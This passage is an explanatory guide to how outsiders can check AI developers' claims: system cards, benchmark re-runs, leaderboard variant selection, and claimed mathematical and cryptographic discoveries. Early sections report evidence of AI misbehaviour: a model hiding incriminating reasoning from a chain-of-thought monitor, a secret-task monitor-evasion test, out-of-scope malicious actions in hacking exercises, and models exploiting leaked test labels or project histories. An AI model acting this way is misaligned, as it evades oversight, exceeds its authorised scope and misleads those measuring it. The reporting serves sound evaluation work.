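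The claim about fewer flags needs the most care. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. With counts this small, the true reduction could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. A bigger problem is that the monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes to itself while working, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. Fewer flags could therefore mean better behaviour or less visible misbehaviour.

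In one correction, OpenAI removed the cases in which either model wrote that it might be in a test, and the reduction was still about 57%. This misses any suspicions the models didn't write down. Someone inside the company could go further by having people label a random sample of both models' runs based only on the actions. OpenAI's tests suggest this would work reasonably well, because monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

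To test the claim about hidden reasoning, OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult maths problems secretly while it did programming work. A monitor that saw everything caught it every time. According to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's confidence that Astra cannot do this seems unjustified. The objection has some force, because the monitor was instructed to look for unrelated maths, and a real monitor would not know what the hidden task was.

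### The people who check the testers

Inside a company, one team runs the tests, a second team reviews them, and a board committee should check that managers listened to the reviewers. For Astra, OpenAI staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, which the published card summarises. A Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Those leaders also had a commercial interest in the launch, which is why companies should involve the board, as the signatories of the White House accord agreed to do.

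The second team should read transcripts and settings as well as scores. In one biology test, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target. It was not meant to know that only one would, but some checkpoints worked this out from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts and is retiring the test. But it missed a faulty setting in its HealthBench run, and corrected Astra's scores on 22 September, 19 days after launch.

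Each layer should leave a record that an auditor can ask for later. The testers should leave a dated report that names the exact version they tested, and the reviewers should record their objections and the testers' replies. The board committee's minutes should show that the committee saw both, and list every case in which managers overruled the reviewers. If a company's reviewers approved all 12 of its releases in a year without a change, an auditor could tell from the objections on file whether the testing was excellent or the review was a formality.

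### Measuring disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. Thirty-four of the indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, and the rest cover the model itself and its use after release. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, but collected the information themselves for six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

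The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. The researchers suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. In October 2025, Klyman took a job at Google, one of the companies scored. The team reports that the scores were already final and that a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's work.

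The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two years' scores are not directly comparable because, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes, the 2025 edition was the first to change the criteria. AI21 Labs is better evidence of a real decline in disclosure. In 2024 it published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training. It did not do so in 2025, though it still had one of the three highest scores.

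The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true or detailed enough to use. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish test results but seldom explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured that second problem on about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. Part of the gap may come from the database, which depends on volunteers and automatic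 converters and could miss a setting that a company mentions only in a long document.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings can produce such gaps honestly, so the gaps don't show that developers inflate their scores, but readers can't tell whether they do without knowing the settings.

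### Signs of poor documentation

A missing card is easy to notice but hard to interpret, as DeepSeek's silence about safety tests showed. Readers can spot a late one by comparing its date with the model's public release date. Other problems emerge when two documents disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post gives 48% as the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target, apparently in the honeypot test. The system card gives 55.4%, and an updated run later in September gave 59.6% for attempted attacks and 53.0% for successful ones. Astra's rate was zero every time, so the comparison between the models holds, but an outsider trying to reproduce the 48% would not know what to count.

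Developers can also get a test condition wrong. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic logged a correction to the result on the Vending-Bench benchmark. Fable 5 performed best at "high" effort, not at "max" effort as first stated. Anyone trying to reproduce the best score from the original text would have used the wrong setting. Change logs help, but they don't always preserve what changed. OpenAI logged the removal of a comparison chart "to reduce confusion", and the chart no longer appears in the current card.

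Changes to tests and thresholds deserve suspicion when a model is close to a threshold. With Astra, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology, added a third new one, and set provisional thresholds for the new tests with advice from 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all of them. OpenAI says it had begun replacing the old tests before it started testing Astra, and it reported the old results one last time. Those were also far below the thresholds, at 0% against a threshold of 30% and 11% against a threshold of 90%. If OpenAI had dropped the old results, readers could not have ruled out that it changed the tests to get a better result. Publishing each threshold before the model is scored would remove the remaining doubt.

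A card can contain bad news and still leave most readers with the wrong impression. Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared Anthropic's June card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that British government testers had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Anthropic included the finding, but under a reassuring headline. The Astra card has a similar weakness. Its opening summary describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor. Much further down, the same British testers report that Astra took malicious actions outside its assigned task in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises when its instructions did not mention internet access. The summary omits this, so it helps to read the outside evaluators' results first.

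Simula also found that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. This kind of omission harms outside checking the most, because a tester would record a low score and have no way to know that the model could do better.

### When withholding is reasonable

Security is the strongest reason to withhold details. OpenAI did not name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into because their makers might not have fixed the flaws. Once the fixes reach users, that reason no longer applies and the company can publish the details.

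The risk of misuse justifies keeping some details secret permanently. OpenAI wrote scenarios in which a specific kind of attacker uses a specific pathogen, and showed them only to selected outsiders. But a company can publish its test scores, its thresholds and the names of the reviewers without teaching anyone to make a weapon, so the risk of misuse is not a good reason to withhold them.

Companies also have good reason to keep test questions private, since published questions can end up in training data. They can still release a few samples and let an outside evaluator run the full set. Privacy is a fair reason to withhold the staff conversations behind the 54,218 coding tasks, but the company can still publish the monitor's instructions and the rules for grading severity.

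Trade secrecy is harder to judge from outside. A new training method may be very valuable to a competitor, but total energy use probably isn't, and AI21 Labs published its figure in 2024 without any obvious harm. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. An AI company could do the same, for instance by letting a few auditors read documents on its premises under a non-disclosure agreement, then publishing a redacted report and giving its board the full one. Trade secrecy is therefore a reason to withhold information from the public, but rarely from every outsider.

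Whatever its reason for withholding details, a developer can state what it left out, why, who has seen it and when it expects to publish it. OpenAI listed the details it left out about the flaws that Astra found, gave its reason and reported that it had told the affected software makers, but it set no publication date.

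## Re-running a benchmark score

Re-running a published score is usually the easiest check for an outsider, because it takes an ordinary user account and no legal powers. It suits fixed questions with known answers, but claimed proofs and tests for dangerous capabilities need other methods. A careless re-run can make an honest developer look dishonest, so the checker has to reproduce the original test closely enough that a different result is evidence against the published score.

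### What has to match

The same benchmark name can refer to different sets of questions. Reuel and colleagues trace GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" to a result that the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported for the advanced-maths part of a subset called MATH-500. Developers also leave tasks out. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of technical trouble with the rest. A model that solved 70% of those 477 and would have failed the other 23 would score 67% on the full set.

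The checker needs the grading method and the scaffold (the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools), as well as the test conditions that a system card should list. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks and publishes the results, has measured how much some of these choices affect scores. The table also includes a range from one of Epoch's charts, as reported in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

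| What changed | Test | Effect on the same model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and randomness setting | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 74% to 80%, within the noise |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points for GPT-5, 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Company hosting the model | GPQA Diamond | About 80% to below 40% for GLM-4.6 |
| Software connection to the model | tau-bench (simulated customer service) | 23 points, according to the developer MiniMax |

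The choice of hosting company can affect a score because many firms serve the same open model and some serve it badly. Epoch found hosts that returned empty answers, cut long ones short or rejected requests when busy. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so its scores at low, medium and high effort were identical. In this experiment, Epoch chose to count failed requests as wrong answers.

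Anyone who gets a surprisingly low score should count the failed and truncated answers before publishing it. In July 2025 Epoch gave xAI's Grok 4 a score of 2% on 48 very hard maths problems, and disclosed that network errors had affected eight of them. If Grok had solved all eight, which is unlikely, its score would have been 19%.

Whether testers should copy the developer's settings depends on what they want to learn. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 guide for outside testers agreed by government institutes, advises always grading answers the same way but varying the prompts to find the best a model can do. To check a developer's claim, it makes sense to run the developer's own setup first and then a plain, common one. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the developer's score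 came from its setup.

### How much difference counts

A score on a limited set of questions is an estimate. Its standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts it, is about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error of 3 points and a 95% range of about 71% to 83%. Testers often run GPQA between 8 and 32 times and average the results, which reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers but not the error from having only 198 questions.

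Epoch AI checked eight published GPQA scores, one per developer. It got 84.5% for GPT-5, against OpenAI's 85.7%, and 67.0% for Llama 4 Maverick, against Meta's 69.8%. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, none of the eight gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

This test can detect only overstatements of about five points or more. Seven of the eight scores came from the companies themselves, and Mistral's came from a third party. Six of the seven company-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged about one point higher. The difference could be due to chance or to the small gain from reporting a good run. The check rules out large exaggerations on this benchmark but not small ones.

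Sometimes the gap between two scores is much too large to be luck. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 could answer 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems that Epoch wrote. The following April, Dataconomy (2025) reported that Epoch's own test gave about 10%. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, so the standard error of the difference is under 4 points, far less than the 15-point gap.

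Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why OpenAI's high score exceeded Epoch's: a better internal scaffold, more computing time per problem, and a different set of problems. OpenAI's research chief had said the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". The company had also published a lower score that matched Epoch's, but people remembered the higher one, which came from a setup that customers could not buy.

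### Four ways a score misleads

| Problem | Sign | What to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model saw the questions or answers | The score drops on new questions of equal difficulty | A run on questions the developer has never held |
| The developer reports only its best result | The score drops when somebody collects fresh data | The number of versions and runs, with every score |
| The tested version is not the one on sale | The names differ, or the public model does worse | A run on the public model |
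| The test allowed a very large budget | One model has two very different scores | The cost or text limit per task |

A model can find leaked answers during a test as well as in its training data. The coding model IQuest-Coder outscored much larger models on SWE-bench, but the test environment apparently contained the full history of each software project, including later changes. The model looked up the fixes there, which only someone who read its working steps could have noticed.

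Budgets are easier to deal with because a tester can publish the limit. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open maths problems, a published scaffold and $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others none. The paper contrasts this with company announcements of solved problems, which rarely mention failed attempts or costs. Independent testers also change their limits. Epoch raised its FrontierMath text limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it, but re-ran only some recent models, so readers have to check which limit applied before comparing old and new scores.

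### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method then turns the wins and losses into a rating that accounts for each opponent's strength.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights and a high Arena score. Researchers found in Meta's fine print that the Arena model was an "experimental chat version" that had been "optimized for conversationality", according to a report from The Verge in the AI Incident Database. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena faulted Meta for not making this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for public review and added the downloadable version to the Arena. That version ranked below older models, including OpenAI's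 GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Wiggers in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions. Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, and it answered that it tries out many versions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times on leaving the company that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported. LeCun was on bad terms with Meta's management by then, but his claim fits the re-test's findings.

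Epoch had checked the public Maverick on GPQA and found nothing wrong. The two results are compatible because a company can report one benchmark fairly and use a special version of the model for another. Confirming one score therefore does not guarantee the others in the launch table.

### What 27 tries do to a score

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported a separate problem, that companies could test unnamed variants on the main Arena and keep the scores of unreleased ones private. Meta had tested 27 variants in the month before the Llama 4 launch, and Google had tested ten between January and March. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs.

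If the 27 variants are equally good, each measured score is the same true score plus random error, typically about one standard error in size. Any one variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977^27, or about 46%. On average, the best of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors above the true score. This inflation grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 0.6 standard errors with two to 1.5 with ten and 2.2 with fifty. It shrinks as votes accumulate, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of votes.

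Singh's team, mostly from the AI company Cohere, tested this on the Arena by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, which is true, since each was about 21 points either way. But a company that can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one benefits from such chance differences.

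The main dispute was over the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues reported two different results from their simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that the spread between the simulated models was arbitrary. It ran its own simulation based on real Arena data and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

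The arithmetic above supports a figure much closer to LMArena's. If 2.2 standard errors equal 11 points, one standard error is about 5 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 10. With as few votes as Cohere's copies had, the standard error is nearer 11 points and the gain about 22. A model with a 10-point lead wins roughly 51% of votes against its rival. That difference is too small for a user to notice, but it can move a model up several places when scores are close.

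Real variants differ in quality, though. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note by the organisers, argues that a company which tests several variants and releases the best one has used the Arena properly, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. But Willison notes that Arena voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of particular lengths, so the winning variant may not be the most accurate. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both strong candidates by the company's internal measures, scored 1,097 and 1,059.

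Private testing also gives a company more of the Arena's questions, which it can train on. When Singh's team raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the result does not carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI model judges the answers.

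Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Cohere competes with the companies it criticised and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena accepted part of the criticism. Under its policy, updated in September 2025, it marks privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on them after release, and it keeps a public list of every retired model. It did not adopt the two strictest proposals, which were to publish every score and to cap the number of private variants (the researchers suggested three at a time). Companies may still test as many as the system has room for.

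New votes reduce the inflation because they aren't affected by the luck that picked the winner. If the site pools old and new votes, an inflation of 10 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 6 after another 2,000. Leaving out the votes from before release would remove the inflation at once.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, which came only shortly before the o3 announcement the next month. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later stated that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had all the questions and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would hold back. Epoch was still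 finalising those 50 problems at the time, so they could not have been a safeguard for o3's December score.

In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders cannot check a verbal promise about training data. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer complained that Epoch's account of the held-back set had been muddled and that OpenAI would still see those 50 questions, if not the answers. A company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them. But hiding the questions completely is difficult, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's service sends that developer the questions.

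A held-back set of 50 problems can also detect only fairly large differences. If a model scored 40% on the other 250, it would have to score about 25% or lower on the held-back set before a tester could be confident that seeing the answers had helped.

Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to publish both without being asked. It has continued to publish these details. On its FrontierMath pages, Epoch states that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it. In its notes on Grok 4, it discloses that xAI paid for that evaluation, that there was no non-disclosure agreement, and that xAI had no say over publication.

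Errors in the test were a bigger problem than its funding. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026, after an AI-assisted review, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Re-running the old version would have repeated those errors. Keeping questions private stops models from learning them, but it also stops outside mathematicians from spotting errors in the answer key.

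### Guessing and consistency

Independent testers can also measure things that developers leave out of their headline scores. Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is based only on the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know.

Two models that each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly look equal in an accuracy table. If the first guesses on 60% of the remaining 400 and the second on 5%, they give 240 and 20 wrong answers respectively. A buyer who has no time to check each answer should care more about that difference than about a few points of accuracy. The guessing rate needs to be read beside accuracy, though, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

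An average score also doesn't show whether a model always fails the same few questions or occasionally fails any of them. A tester can measure this consistency by asking each question several times, in slightly different wordings, and counting how many the model gets right every time.

Occasional errors add up over a long task. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets five answers in a row right 86% of the time (0.97^5) and twenty in a row 54% of the time.

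### From a confirmed score to real work

Much office work consists of long chains like that, but classic benchmarks mostly don't. Epoch AI describes these benchmarks as usually text-only, easy to grade and quick to finish. It considers GPQA, the best known of them, saturated, meaning that the top models all score too highly for it to separate them. The international guide warns that testers who grade by machine drift towards skills that a machine can grade, and recommends comparing automatic marks with human judgement on a representative sample.

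A successful re-run confirms that a particular version of a model, with particular tools, gets a certain share of certain questions right. Customers who want to know how well the model does their own work have to test it on that work. A law firm that needs a model to find deadlines in contracts could take 200 old contracts whose deadlines it already knows, run each one three times with the version and settings it would use, and count a contract as correct only if all three runs are right.

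Suppose the developer's confirmed score on a public contract test is 97% and the firm gets 170 out of 200, or 85%, on its own contracts. The standard error is 2.5 points, so the firm's true rate is probably between 80% and 90%, and luck does not explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the stricter rule of three correct runs, and the firm can measure that part by also scoring each run separately. The rest comes from the difference in contracts. A lawyer can read the 30 failures in a day or two and see whether a routine check by staff would have caught them.

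## Checking a claimed discovery

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a public list of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that already solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

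The mathematician Mark Sellke had accurately described the same ten problems as "listed as open". Finding forgotten solutions is useful. Bloom agreed that the papers solved the problems, and Weil's claim was wrong only because the solutions were not new.

A benchmark comes with an answer key, but a discovery doesn't, so a checker has to ask four separate questions.

| Question | Who can answer it | What they need |
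| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the result correct? | Specialists, or anyone with a computer if there is a formal proof | The full argument or the proof code |
| Is it new? | People who know the older literature | A precise statement of the result, and time to search |
| How much did the AI do? | The developer, or an auditor with access to its records | Prompts, transcripts and failed attempts |
| Who deserves credit? | Researchers in the field | The earlier work and, in a dispute, the developer's data records |

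### Is it new?

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college, made a similar mistake two months after Weil. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Barreto posted an AI-written proof of Problem 333 on Christmas morning, believing that no human had solved it. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. In January the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof, which is the most a novelty check can establish because any search might miss a forgotten paper.

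Rediscovery is common. A team led by Google DeepMind ran the Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and reported four new solutions and nine forgotten old ones. Anyone who hears that an AI has solved a problem on such a list should ask who searched the literature, and where. Emailing Bloom and a specialist or two before the announcement would have spared Weil the embarrassment.

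### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematicians have traditionally checked a proof by reading it. In May 2026, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians confirmed the argument and wrote a simpler version. Readers also catch errors that a developer misses. OpenAI published attempts at all ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof, and expert feedback overturned one that the company had been confident in, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. But there are too few readers to check every proof. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI wrote and checked and that no human will ever read.

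Proof checkers are computer programs that do most of the work of checking a mathematical proof. In Lean, the most prominent one, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and a core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the code, and whether or not anyone understands it.

A checker still has to look for gaps the author left on purpose. Lean lets authors mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", or add an axiom, a statement Lean accepts without proof. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The physics paper *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) reports that its main results depend only on the three standard axioms of Lean's logic, with no added axioms.

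The harder task is to confirm that the formal theorem means what its author says. The statement "Every prime number divisible by 10 is a perfect square" is true only because no prime number is divisible by 10, and Lean would accept a proof of it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which tested a model on 100 conjectures, warns that a formal proof can pass because the theorem has an impossible condition like this one, or because it is weaker than intended. The risk is greater in advanced subjects, where Lean's mathematical library lacks many standard objects and authors have to define their own. Someone who knows the subject must then read the final theorem and every definition it uses, but not the proof.

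A formal proof also doesn't certify the written paper published with it. OpenAI released both for its 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and argues that the Lean code proves a weaker version of one intermediate step, Lemma 8.6, by a different route. This doesn't undermine the theorem, because the kernel checked a complete argument for the final statement. But a mathematician who wants to build on Lemma 8.6 as printed has only the printed proof to rely on.

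### The Yang–Mills proof and its committee

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. But nobody had shown that the equations define a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar Millennium Prize for proving this and the "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

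On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence part for the pure theory, which leaves out matter particles such as quarks. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University and has persistently criticized the announcement, quotes its timeline in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The model produced a written proof on 9 September, and OpenAI finished the Lean version on 16 October. The company asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, to lead a committee with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

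The written proof is 1,147 pages long, so a referee reading ten pages a day would need 23 working weeks. The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November, 15 days after the announcement. It could move that fast because it checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. Jaffe was especially well placed to judge this because he wrote the official description of the problem with the physicist Edward Witten. The members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

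The committee could reasonably accept the theorem without following the argument, because the kernel had already checked the logic. But physicists still lacked an explanation. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, described the result as certainty without clarity, according to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. The model's proof also relied on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that "ten Balabans" would have solved the problem by the 1990s.

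Woit accepts that the code proves something but disputes that it is half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description, which says "We specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness) as the solution". Mathematicians build a Yang-Mills theory as the limit of ever finer approximations. A compactness argument shows that some of the approximations approach a limit, but not that they all approach the same one. OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that it has not proved that the limit is unique when the volume of space becomes infinite, or that there is a mass gap.

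The official description makes an exception for proofs that also establish further properties of the limit, so the dispute is whether OpenAI's proof establishes enough of them. Woit thinks it doesn't, while the committee judged that the proof solves the first half of the problem. Lean can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what the question meant. The Clay Institute, which set the question, would have to decide.

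The committee's approval also covers less than OpenAI announced. The company claimed a proof for quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks, and another for a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles. In late November the committee's assessments of both claims were still highly incomplete, according to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. Woit adds that the supposed completion has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model.

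Until then the committee had kept the 1,147 pages private. It argued that it was responsible for checking an important claim before distributing it, although a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had called for immediate release. OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so the delay mainly kept critics from answering it. The Lean code, which came out first, was more useful for checking correctness because outsiders could run it.

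Even a complete formal proof can't show that a physical theory describes nature, so experiments have to test that. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026), whose own results have a Lean proof, warns that much more can go wrong in physics than a faulty deduction.

### How much did the AI do?

"Solved by AI" can describe very different divisions of labour between people and AI. The mathematical ideas came from GPT-5.2, but Barreto and Price chose the problems, learned to present each one to it as easier than it was, and decided which answers to keep. Price would also give an answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot, ask it to find mistakes, and repeat this until an answer held up.

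The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a paper in which the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph as human- or AI-written and linked to the prompts and conversations. This takes a lot of work, and the labels don't show how much a well-chosen prompt contributed. But the labels and links let a reader check the claim that the AI worked without human help, which a press release does not.

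Failed attempts also matter when judging a claimed discovery. In May 2026 a DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for every problem attempted, the whole run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per problem solved. That is still cheap for research, but about 40 times what a casual reader might assume. Readers can calculate this because DeepMind disclosed the number of problems attempted, which company announcements of solved problems rarely include.

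### Who deserves credit?

OpenAI says it will not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, outside expert groups get credit for the explanations they write and must make sure that the results acknowledge the researchers whose ideas the models used. This makes people who know the literature responsible for attribution, but it also lets the company announce a result before anyone has worked out whose ideas are in it.

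The Navier–Stokes proof shows how messy checking a claimed discovery can become. The model used an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed, according to Scientific American. The night before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster revealed a closely related result on a simpler set of fluid equations. He had obtained it with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, and they had used OpenAI's products in their work. Buckmaster asked whether their data had helped the model, but stressed that he was not making an accusation.

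Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before it became public. The company also wrote that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It later gave The New York Times a more strongly worded statement. Mathematicians who can trace forcing through published papers have no way to trace a private conversation through a training run. An auditor with access to OpenAI's data records could at least look for evidence that the pair's data was used.

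### A result that outsiders cannot see

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders therefore have no theorem to read or code to run, and can't compare the findings with earlier work.

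As with the software flaws that GPT-6 Astra found, secrecy gives defenders time to act. Cryptographers can usually check such claims once they see the details. In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, and a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is easy to verify. It takes a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, and confirming it may require a formal proof and experts to check the theorem statement.

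Anthropic also published its November research on lattice cryptography, the basis of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Sen reports in *NSA says AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* that the company first showed the results to the US government and to outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group. One member told ITPro that the group had concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs. That number far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the public got a clear answer from named experts.

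Governments confirmed the December findings. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. This is better evidence than the companies' word, because the agency has its own experts and nothing to sell. But Whitehouse gave no specifics, so the public can't tell whether British experts reproduced the result or relied on an American account of it.

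The companies' conduct is evidence too. They are moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which is expensive and would make little sense if they doubted the findings. They also made their discoveries separately, which makes the findings more credible, though they have not said whether they found the same weakness.

Journalists have established who knows about the findings but not what the findings are. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him. Asked what was affected, he answered "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography", according to Gongora, in *Digital security*. These two systems protect much of today's internet traffic. But the US guidance does not mention any algorithm being broken or weakened, so Prince's answer is more useful as advice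 on what to replace than as a description of the discovery.

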